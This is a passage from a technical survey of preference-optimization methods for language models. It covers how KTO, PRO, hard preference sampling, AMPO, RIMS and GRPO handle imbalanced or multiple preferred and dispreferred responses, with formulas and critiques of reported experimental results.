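To test whether KTO needs balanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly removed increasing shares of the preferred responses and trained Llama-7B on the rest. Removing 90% left one preferred response for every ten dispreferred ones. At this ratio, they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, so the total weight of the preferred responses was four thirds that of the dispreferred ones. The KTO model still did better than a DPO model trained on the complete pairs.

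This shows that KTO can work at 1:10, but the DPO model was not a demanding baseline. In the same paper, preference training brought practically no gain over supervised fine-tuning for models up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also don't report a run at 1:10 without the extra weight, so it's unclear how much the weight contributed.

The remaining ten percent probably still included many thousands of preferred responses, because the training set combined three collections and Anthropic's dialogue data alone has about 170,000 pairs.

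### Missing pairs without imbalance

Losing one response from each pair doesn't necessarily create an imbalance, because the ratio of desirable to undesirable responses can stay at 1:1. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant conversations with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all responses and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were between 3 and 4 percentage points.

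Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, ran a similar test with another single-response loss, Bidirectional Negative Feedback. They start from the problem that training a model to lower token probabilities can make it collapse. For a token with probability $\pi$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $1 - \pi$. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore increases the slope from 0.1 to 0.9, so the change speeds up, whereas it slows down when the probability is raised.

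Their loss makes the slope shrink as the policy's probability for a token moves away from the reference model's in either direction. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4, the slope starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.3 when the policy's probability reaches either 0.2 or 0.7. The loss averages over a response's tokens and has no $\beta$. It also has no class weights, so 1:7 data would again produce about seven times as much push down as up unless developers add them.

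Mao and colleagues randomly hid either the preferred or the dispreferred response of each pair and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 48.4%, compared with 52.1% with training on the complete pairs and 36.1% before training. On school mathematics problems, it scored 80.1%, compared with 77.0% with the complete pairs. Halving the number of responses while keeping the two kinds about equal therefore did limited damage.

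### Proximalized preference optimization

Guo and colleagues propose proximalized preference optimization (PRO), a loss that can use pairs, scores or single labels. It is unrelated to Preference Ranking Optimization, which has the same abbreviation.

The method starts from the observation that the DPO loss, if averaged over all possible pairs of responses, would split into two parts. The first pushes each response up or down according to how often it beats other responses. The second doesn't use the labels and keeps the implicit rewards of different responses close together. In practice, DPO computes both parts only on the labelled pair. The second part then limits the gap between those two responses' rewards but doesn't keep them close to the rewards of other responses the model could write, so both labelled responses can become less likely.

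The remedy is to include all the unlabelled responses in the second part. Since no one can list them, Guo and colleagues treat them as one combined response, whose probability is 1 minus that of the labelled ones. That probability stays so close to 1 that its implicit reward is practically zero. For a single labelled response, the loss then amounts to

$$-s\,\hat{r} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\log \sigma(\hat{r}) + \log \sigma(-\hat{r})\Big]$$

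where $s$ is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a preferred response and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a dispreferred one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the restraint. The push on the response is

$$s - \alpha\big(\sigma(\hat{r}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

It starts at one half in either direction and reaches zero at an implicit reward of about ±0.85 for $\alpha = 2.5$ and ±0.11 for $\alpha = 17.5$. Beyond that point, the restraint pulls the response back. Multiplying a response's whole loss by a class weight changes the speed of training but not this balance point.

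### Keeping 1% of one kind

To test extreme imbalance, Guo and colleagues removed 99% of either the preferred or the dispreferred responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained Pythia-6.9B on each dataset with KTO and with their own method. Both methods used the values of $\beta$ that had worked best on the full data and class weights that gave preferred and dispreferred responses equal total weight. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

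| Data kept | Proximalized preference optimization | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of preferred, all dispreferred | 5.57% | 22.56% |
| All preferred, 1% of dispreferred | 48.87% | 48.33% |

Both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens when there were few preferred responses, but came fairly close to the 53.37% that the new method had reached on the full data when there were few dispreferred ones.

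The researchers suspected that training had moved the policies too far. They first raised $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold, which didn't solve the problem. Then they raised $\alpha$, a parameter in their own method that KTO doesn't have.

| $\alpha$ | 1% of preferred kept | 1% of dispreferred kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| 10 | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| 17.5 | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| 25 | 52.02% | 47.94% |

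The two settings differ in the maximum strength of the restraint. Its strength on any response can never exceed $\alpha/2$, which is 1.25 at $\alpha = 2.5$ and 8.75 at $\alpha = 17.5$. Raising $\beta$ makes the restraint reach this limit after a smaller change in probability, without changing the limit. If the limit is low, the restraint may be too weak to hold the policy back when thousands of updates on other responses move it in one direction.

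The recovery is impressive, but 57.21% doesn't show that training on 1% of the preferred responses is better than training on all of them. The researchers had set $\alpha$ to 2.5 for the full data to match the results of their pairwise version, not to get the highest win rate, so a larger value might have helped on the full data too. They had also fine-tuned Pythia on the dataset's preferred responses before preference training, apparently on all of them, so the policy had already learned to imitate good answers missing from the reduced dataset.

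KTO's result might also improve with other settings. The researchers used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every method, a tenth of the starting point Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. But a higher rate could push a policy that has already moved too far even further.

### A diffusion language model

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills in many positions in parallel over several steps. The exact probability it assigns to a response takes too much computation to calculate, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to use an estimate. The method masks random parts of a response and measures how well the model restores them, which gives a lower bound on the log-probability.

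They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on about 13,500 labelled responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model beat the original 65.9% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The researchers then removed some of either the preferred or the dispreferred responses and adjusted the class weights so that $\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$. Both removals made results worse, but removing preferred responses did much more harm.

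The class weights were balanced in both cases, so unequal weight at the start can't explain the difference. The balance may have shifted later in training, because this version of KTO uses the average implicit reward of the whole batch as its reference point. Suppose one preferred response has an implicit reward of 1 and seven dispreferred ones have −1. The average is −0.75, close to the dispreferred responses, so each of them keeps nearly the maximum push of 0.25, while the push on the preferred response falls to 0.126 before weighting. Even with a class weight of 7, the total push up is then only about half the total push down. But the same thing would happen to dispreferred responses if they were the rare kind, so this effect doesn't explain why a lack of preferred responses was worse.

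### Unequal weight or too few good examples

Imbalance can harm training because the larger group influences the model more than the smaller one, or because there are too few good examples to learn from. Class weights address the first problem but not the second, since they only make the same few examples count more.

The UltraFeedback test with different values of $\lambda_D$ shows that unequal weight can lower scores even when both kinds of response are plentiful. The two 2025 studies support the second explanation, because both equalized the class weights and still found that losing preferred responses did more damage than losing dispreferred ones. None of the studies compares the same imbalanced data with and without class weights, so the size of the weighting effect at ratios of 1:7 or 1:100 is unknown.

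"Too few good examples" can mean that the data contains too little information about what a good answer looks like, or that upward updates are too rare to keep the policy stable. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest the second, because a stronger restraint raised the win rate from 5.57% to 57.21% without adding any preferred responses. Their batches held 64 responses, so at a 1:100 ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, about 53% of batches would contain no preferred response. Equal weights balance the upward and downward pushes on average over the dataset, but more than half of the updates would still push only downward.

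If the ratio were reversed, the same share of updates would only raise the probability of responses, which resembles supervised fine-tuning and is much less likely to break a model. In a separate test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO on preferred responses alone averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks, about the same as the 29.7 from supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

The number of preferred responses may matter more than the ratio. At 1:10, the 2024 experiment probably still had many thousands of preferred responses. Keeping 1% of Anthropic's data leaves about 1,700, and if half of the diffusion model's training data were preferred, keeping 10% of those would leave fewer than 700. The models and methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

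Training on 1% of the preferred and 1% of the dispreferred responses would help to separate the remaining explanations for the collapse. If this small, balanced dataset worked well at the original settings, the surplus of dispreferred responses would be the likely cause. If it also failed, the small number of preferred responses would be the more likely cause.

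## Selecting and weighting dispreferred responses

When a prompt has one preferred response and many dispreferred ones, developers don't have to train on all the dispreferred ones equally. Recent methods sample one dispreferred response at a time, select a few varied ones, merge them into one, or weight each response by how far its score is from the prompt's average.

### Drawing hard examples more often

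Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, proposed hard preference sampling. It takes the highest-scoring response as the only preferred one and draws one of the others as the dispreferred one, with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma S_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma S_j}}$$

where $S_i$ is the score of response $i$, the sum runs over all the dispreferred responses, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A dispreferred response with a high score is "hard" because it is close to the best one. Zou and colleagues argue that a policy that has learned to tell these two apart will reject the worse responses more easily. The table gives the chance of each draw in the invented record, where the response scored 9 is preferred.

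| Score | $\gamma = -1$ | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 (each) | 3.1% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 14.3% | 0.1% |

In the experiments, $\gamma$ rises in steps from −5 to 5, so the early draws favour the worst responses, and only the second half of training concentrates on the hard ones.

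The drawn response $y$ stands in for all $n-1$ dispreferred responses, so the loss multiplies its term by that number:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat{r}_1}}{e^{\hat{r}_1} + (n-1)\,e^{\hat{r}_y}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_y - \log(n-1)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}_1$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response. The right-hand side is DPO with an added margin of $\log(n-1)$. With eight responses, training starts by pushing the preferred response up and the drawn one down with a weight of 0.875 each, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Averaged over many draws at $\gamma = 1$, the response scored 8 gets a weight of −0.80 and the other six get −0.08 in total.

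Each step processes only two responses, so training took 64.4 hours, about as long as with ordinary pairs (62.8) and much less than with Plackett–Luce (168.4).

Zou and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far the trained parameters can be from the ideal ones. With $m$ prompts and $n$ responses per prompt, the bound is of order $n/\sqrt{m}$ for their loss, hard preference sampling, and $n^2/\sqrt{m}$ for Plackett–Luce. Doubling the number of responses doubles the first bound and quadruples the second, while quadrupling the number of prompts halves both. They conclude that hard preference sampling needs less data, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. A correct full ranking also contains all the information given by knowing the best response.

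### Larger margins, similar answers

For the main test, Zou and colleagues generated 100 additional responses per prompt in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The table compares versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO's implicit reward but different losses. BLEU measures word overlap with the dataset's preferred answers, and the reward comes from ArmoRM, which was not used in training. The reward margin measures how much more training raised the log-probability of preferred test responses than of dispreferred ones.

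| Loss | BLEU | Reward | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.220 | 0.425 | – |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.230 | 0.430 | −0.795 |
| Best against worst | 0.230 | 0.431 | 0.349 |
| Hard preference sampling | 0.232 | 0.430 | 2.723 |

The margin rose almost eightfold compared with pairing the best response against the worst, while BLEU and reward stayed about the same. Zou and colleagues interpret a higher margin as a sign of fewer harmful answers. But the margin measures how the policy scores existing responses, and it can grow without the policy writing better answers.

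The added term $\log(n-1)$ may explain part of the increase. It is 1.4 for five responses and 4.6 for 100, so longer lists need a wider gap to reach the same loss. The measured margin grew from 0.60 with five responses to 2.72 with 100, while the margin for best against worst grew from 0.17 to 0.35. Training ordinary DPO with the same added margin would show how much of the gain comes from the hard examples.

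The advantage also depends on the settings. All the figures in the table use $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the margins were −0.15 with hard preference sampling and −0.21 without it. At $\beta = 1$, hard preference sampling did slightly worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the margins were −5.36 and −5.44.

Direct comparisons of answers favour the method more clearly. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the method's answers won 58.7% of comparisons with those of the best-against-worst model and lost 13.6%. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts, and the method averaged 3.93 out of 5, against 3.82 for the best-against-worst model. It is unclear why the difference was so large with Qwen as the judge when ArmoRM scores showed none.

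### When the near-best response is a good answer

Hard preference sampling can train the policy against good responses, because a response that scores almost as high as the best one is often good too. In the invented record, the response scoring 8 would clear a pass mark of 7, yet at $\gamma = 1$ it is drawn as the dispreferred response nine times out of ten. The preference label may also be wrong, because noise in the scoring can easily reverse the order of two responses with close scores, such as 8 and 9. Longer lists make this worse, since the two highest of 100 normally distributed scores are on average only 0.36 standard deviations apart.

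Some experiments support the objection. Xiao and colleagues got their worst results when the dispreferred response scored nearly as high as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer one good refusal over another weakened its refusals in general. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open DPO datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. In most task categories, a non-negligible share of the labels didn't match the scores. This suggests that questionable labels are common, but the reward model may be wrong instead, and the comparison doesn't show that the mismatched pairs are the ones whose responses are close in quality.

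Other results suggest that the damage can be small. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training against the second-best of five responses instead of the worst did little harm. The policy that Zou and colleagues trained lost no reward, perhaps because half of its training favoured poor responses.

The objection therefore seems strongest when all the responses come from one capable model and the task is ordinary helpfulness. It is weaker for safety data in which only the top response is free of harmful content, which is the case Zou and colleagues had in mind. They say they can't guarantee the others are harmless and would rather reject a good answer than accept a harmful one. But they also applied the method to general dialogue, using responses from a model that had already been preference-trained, and many of the near-best responses were probably fine.

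For prompts with two valid answers, they suggest adding a second loss in which the second-best response is the preferred one. In their formulation, the original loss still treats that response as dispreferred. In the invented record, with equal weight on both losses, the 8 would get −0.80 from the original loss and +0.86 from the new one, for a net push of +0.06. Removing the 8 from the original draw would avoid this conflict. They report no experiment with the extension.

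Deciding which responses to remove requires a standard of acceptability as well as a ranking. The reward model in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* provides such a standard, because its zero point is the value annotators place on rejecting every response. The standard varies by prompt, since people tolerate more flaws in answers to some prompts than to others. Developers could exclude responses with positive rewards from the draw and look for hard examples only among the rest. If the zero point in the invented record were 7, the response scored 5 would get about 52% of the draws at $\gamma = 1$, and each response scored 4 would get about 19%.

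### Covering different kinds of failure

Drawing by score alone also ignores whether two bad responses are bad in the same way. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, short for active multi-preference optimization, train on one preferred response and a small set of dispreferred ones chosen for variety. They sampled 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a Skywork reward model. They also converted each response into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of responses with similar content. The highest-scoring response is the preferred one, and there are three ways to choose $k$ dispreferred ones:

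- Bottom-K takes the $k$ lowest scores.
- Coreset sorts the responses into $k$ clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster.
- Opt-Select looks for $k$ responses such that every other response, especially a poor one, is close to at least one of them.

Suppose that $k = 3$ in the invented record, and that the responses scored 1, 2 and 3 all invent facts, the two 4s refuse to answer, and the 5 and the 8 are correct but differ in clarity. Bottom-K picks the 1, 2 and 3, which all have the same fault. Coreset picks the 1, one of the 4s and the 5. But clustering can also select a good answer. If the 8 were in a cluster of its own, Coreset would have to mark it as dispreferred.

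Opt-Select chooses the set $S$ of dispreferred responses that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\bar{r} - r_i} \min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of responses $i$ and $j$. A poor response far from every selected one adds the most to the cost. An exact solver can find the minimum. A faster search starts from a random set and swaps responses in and out as long as this lowers the cost, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the result costs at most five times the minimum.

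The argument for this formula assumes that making one response less likely also limits the probability of similar ones. Gupta and colleagues claim that, under this assumption, Opt-Select allows the highest expected reward. But their assumptions also let the best response take all of the probability, which would give the same maximum whichever dispreferred responses a developer selected. The formula can also select good answers as dispreferred. Because rewards stay between 0 and 1, the worst response can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the best, so embeddings can easily outweigh quality.

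The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AMPO uses REFA's loss, and the baseline trains on the best and worst responses with SimPO.

| Dispreferred responses | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Worst only (SimPO) | 47.6% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Bottom-K | 50.8% | 50.5% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
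| Coreset | 52.4% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 51.2% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

Bottom-K, which doesn't consider variety, achieves two thirds of Coreset's gain over SimPO in length-controlled win rate. That part of the gain may come from using several dispreferred responses or from the different loss. Coreset adds another 1.6 points, about the size of the standard errors that similar experiments report on this benchmark. Its 4.1-point lead on Arena-Hard is better evidence that variety helps. Coreset also did better than Opt-Select on every measure, though its procedure is simpler. Gupta and colleagues found that win rates generally fell as they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, but Coreset and Opt-Select lost less than Bottom-K.

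### Merging several responses into one

A loss can combine the dispreferred responses instead of choosing among them. *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for small language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Irrelevant passages easily mislead small models, and the questions require facts from several documents.

The model being trained writes its own data. To produce a preferred response, it receives the documents, the question and the correct answer, and writes out its reasoning. Tian and colleagues keep the response if its final answer matches the correct one. The dispreferred responses are the model's ordinary answers, written without seeing the solution. Tian and colleagues don't describe checking that these are wrong. On one of the benchmarks, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answers 29% of questions correctly without the solution, so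 a fair number of dispreferred responses may have correct answers.

Several runs per question give several responses of each kind. The smoothing function LogSumExp reduces each group to a single value:

$$\text{LSE}_\tau(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{\tau} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tau x_i}$$

The parameter $\tau > 0$ sets how closely the result follows the largest value. RIMS then defines the log-probabilities of two pseudo-responses:

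$$\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_w) = -\text{LSE}_\tau\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_w^1), \dots\big), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_l) = \text{LSE}_\tau\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l^1), \dots\big)$$

The pseudo-responses $\tilde{y}_w$ and $\tilde{y}_l$ are numbers, not text, and they replace the two log-probabilities in DPO or a similar loss. $\tilde{y}_w$ is close to the log-probability of the least likely preferred response, and $\tilde{y}_l$ is close to that of the most likely dispreferred response, so training concentrates on the cases that the policy currently gets most wrong. The table shows how the gradient is divided among three responses in a group when their log-probabilities are −20, −21 and −25 and $\tau = 1$.

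| Log-probability | Share if preferred | Share if dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.7% | 72.7% |
| −21 | 1.8% | 26.8% |
| −25 | 97.6% | 0.5% |

MPO also pushes hardest against the dispreferred response whose probability has risen most, but among preferred responses it favours the one already ahead, whereas RIMS favours the one behind. The response that is behind may simply be the longest, because log-probabilities are summed over tokens.

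The shares in each group add up to 100%, so having more dispreferred responses doesn't by itself increase the total downward push. RIMS could therefore handle a 1:7 ratio, but its experiments used equal numbers of preferred and dispreferred responses.

RoseRAG, an earlier method, pairs the least likely preferred response with the most likely dispreferred one before training and keeps that pair throughout, whereas RIMS recalculates the shares as the policy changes. The table compares the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one on 500 questions per benchmark.

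| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 1.5B, RoseRAG | Qwen2.5 1.5B, RIMS | Gemma 2 2B, RoseRAG | Gemma 2 2B, RIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.6 | 39.0 | 41.4 | 42.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.6 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| MultiHopRAG | 45.4 | 52.6 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.4 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

RIMS did at least as well in every comparison, but with 500 questions the standard error of each figure is up to 2.2 points, and only the 7-point gain on MultiHopRAG is clearly larger than that. A plain average of each group came close to RIMS. On MultiHopRAG, averaging scored 48.0 with groups of three and 50.6 with groups of four, while RIMS scored 50.8 and 52.4.

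Merging more responses didn't keep improving results. On HotPotQA, accuracy fell as the groups grew. Tian and colleagues think that the additional, easier responses dilute the influence of the hardest ones. They adjust $\tau$ to keep the smoothed value within a set distance of the true maximum, but this doesn't correct how the push is divided among the responses.

### Centring scores on the group's mean

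Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no rule for choosing dispreferred responses. The policy writes a group of responses, often called rollouts, and each one receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. Suppose one of eight responses succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The seven failures total −2.65, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

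They cancel for any numbers of successes and failures, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero:

| Successes in eight | Each success | Each failure | Total each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Centring therefore balances every prompt, which class weights can't do. The balance is exact for the first update after sampling. Later updates on the same responses can be unbalanced, because GRPO's clipping removes the gradient for any token whose probability has already moved too far.

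With graded scores, centring also avoids the problem of the near-best response. In the invented record, the 9 gets +1.73 and the 8 gets +1.35. The two 4s get only −0.19 each, so a small scoring error near the mean has little effect.

When all eight responses in a group fail, or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. In training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal. At that rate, a developer has to sample about 1.5 times as many prompts as the batch holds to fill it with useful ones.

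### Finding a success on hard prompts

The most direct remedy is to sample more responses to hard prompts and fewer to easy ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains that two to four responses to an easier question may already include a success and a failure, while eight responses to a harder one may all fail. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) removes redundant responses from the update and uses the record of these removals to decide how many responses to sample for each question later.

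Zhang and colleagues start with eight responses per prompt out of a budget of 16. Prompts without a success get two more responses at a time until a response succeeds or the shared budget runs out. This raised the proportion of prompts with at least one success by 26%.

### Choosing which responses to train on

When a group contains both successes and failures, developers can also train on only some of them. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, do this because generating responses is much easier to scale than training on them. In their measurements, raising the number of responses per GPU from 8 to 512 cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, but training ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU.

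Xu and colleagues' method, PODS, generates many responses and keeps the $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. With $m = 4$, it keeps the responses with rewards 9, 8, 2 and 1 from the invented record. For pass-or-fail rewards, it keeps equal numbers of successes and failures if there are enough of each. If 10 of 64 responses succeed and $m = 16$, PODS trains on eight successes and eight failures, with advantages of +1 and −1. If only four succeed, it keeps all four and 12 failures.

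GRPO with PODS reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster in tests on school mathematics, harder mathematics and chemistry, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Keeping only the highest-reward responses can do much worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative feedback. With pass-or-fail rewards, there is also a simpler cause, which is that PODS recalculates the advantages on the chosen subset, and they are all zero if every response in it is a success. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) uses the same selection of the highest- and lowest-reward responses to train a small and a large model together on the small model's responses.

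Zhang and colleagues reduce the failures directly. When fewer than half of the responses succeed, they keep every success and $k$ failures for each one. To choose $k$, they derive a bound on the squared size of the gradient:

$$\|G\|^2 \le p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{+} - g_{-}\|^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of successes among the responses kept, and $g_{+}$ and $g_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the successes and the failures. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.11 at 1:7 and peaks at 0.25 at 1:1, which is their argument for keeping equal numbers of successes and failures. But a larger gradient isn't necessarily more useful. Averaging over one failure instead of seven makes $g_{-}$ noisier, and noise also increases the distance between $g_{+}$ and $g_{-}$.

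The full method used about 48% less computation than GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% less for the 7-billion-parameter model, with equal or slightly better accuracy. It trained on an average of 4.6 responses per prompt instead of 16. These savings come from the combination of the extra sampling, the smaller groups and the treatment of groups without a signal, so they don't show that 1:1 is the best ratio.

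For groups that still have only failures or only successes, Zhang and colleagues replace the observed success rate with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1:

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{c + 1}{n + 2}$$

Here $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts. With no success in eight attempts, the estimate is 0.1. Every failure is then below the assumed average and is pushed down, and there is no success to push up. The group now provides a training signal, but its pushes no longer cancel out as they would with centring. Many such updates could be harmful, since a surplus of downward pushes may have broken the models that Guo and colleagues trained on 1% of the preferred responses. Zhang and colleagues limit the risk by keeping only about four responses from each of these groups.
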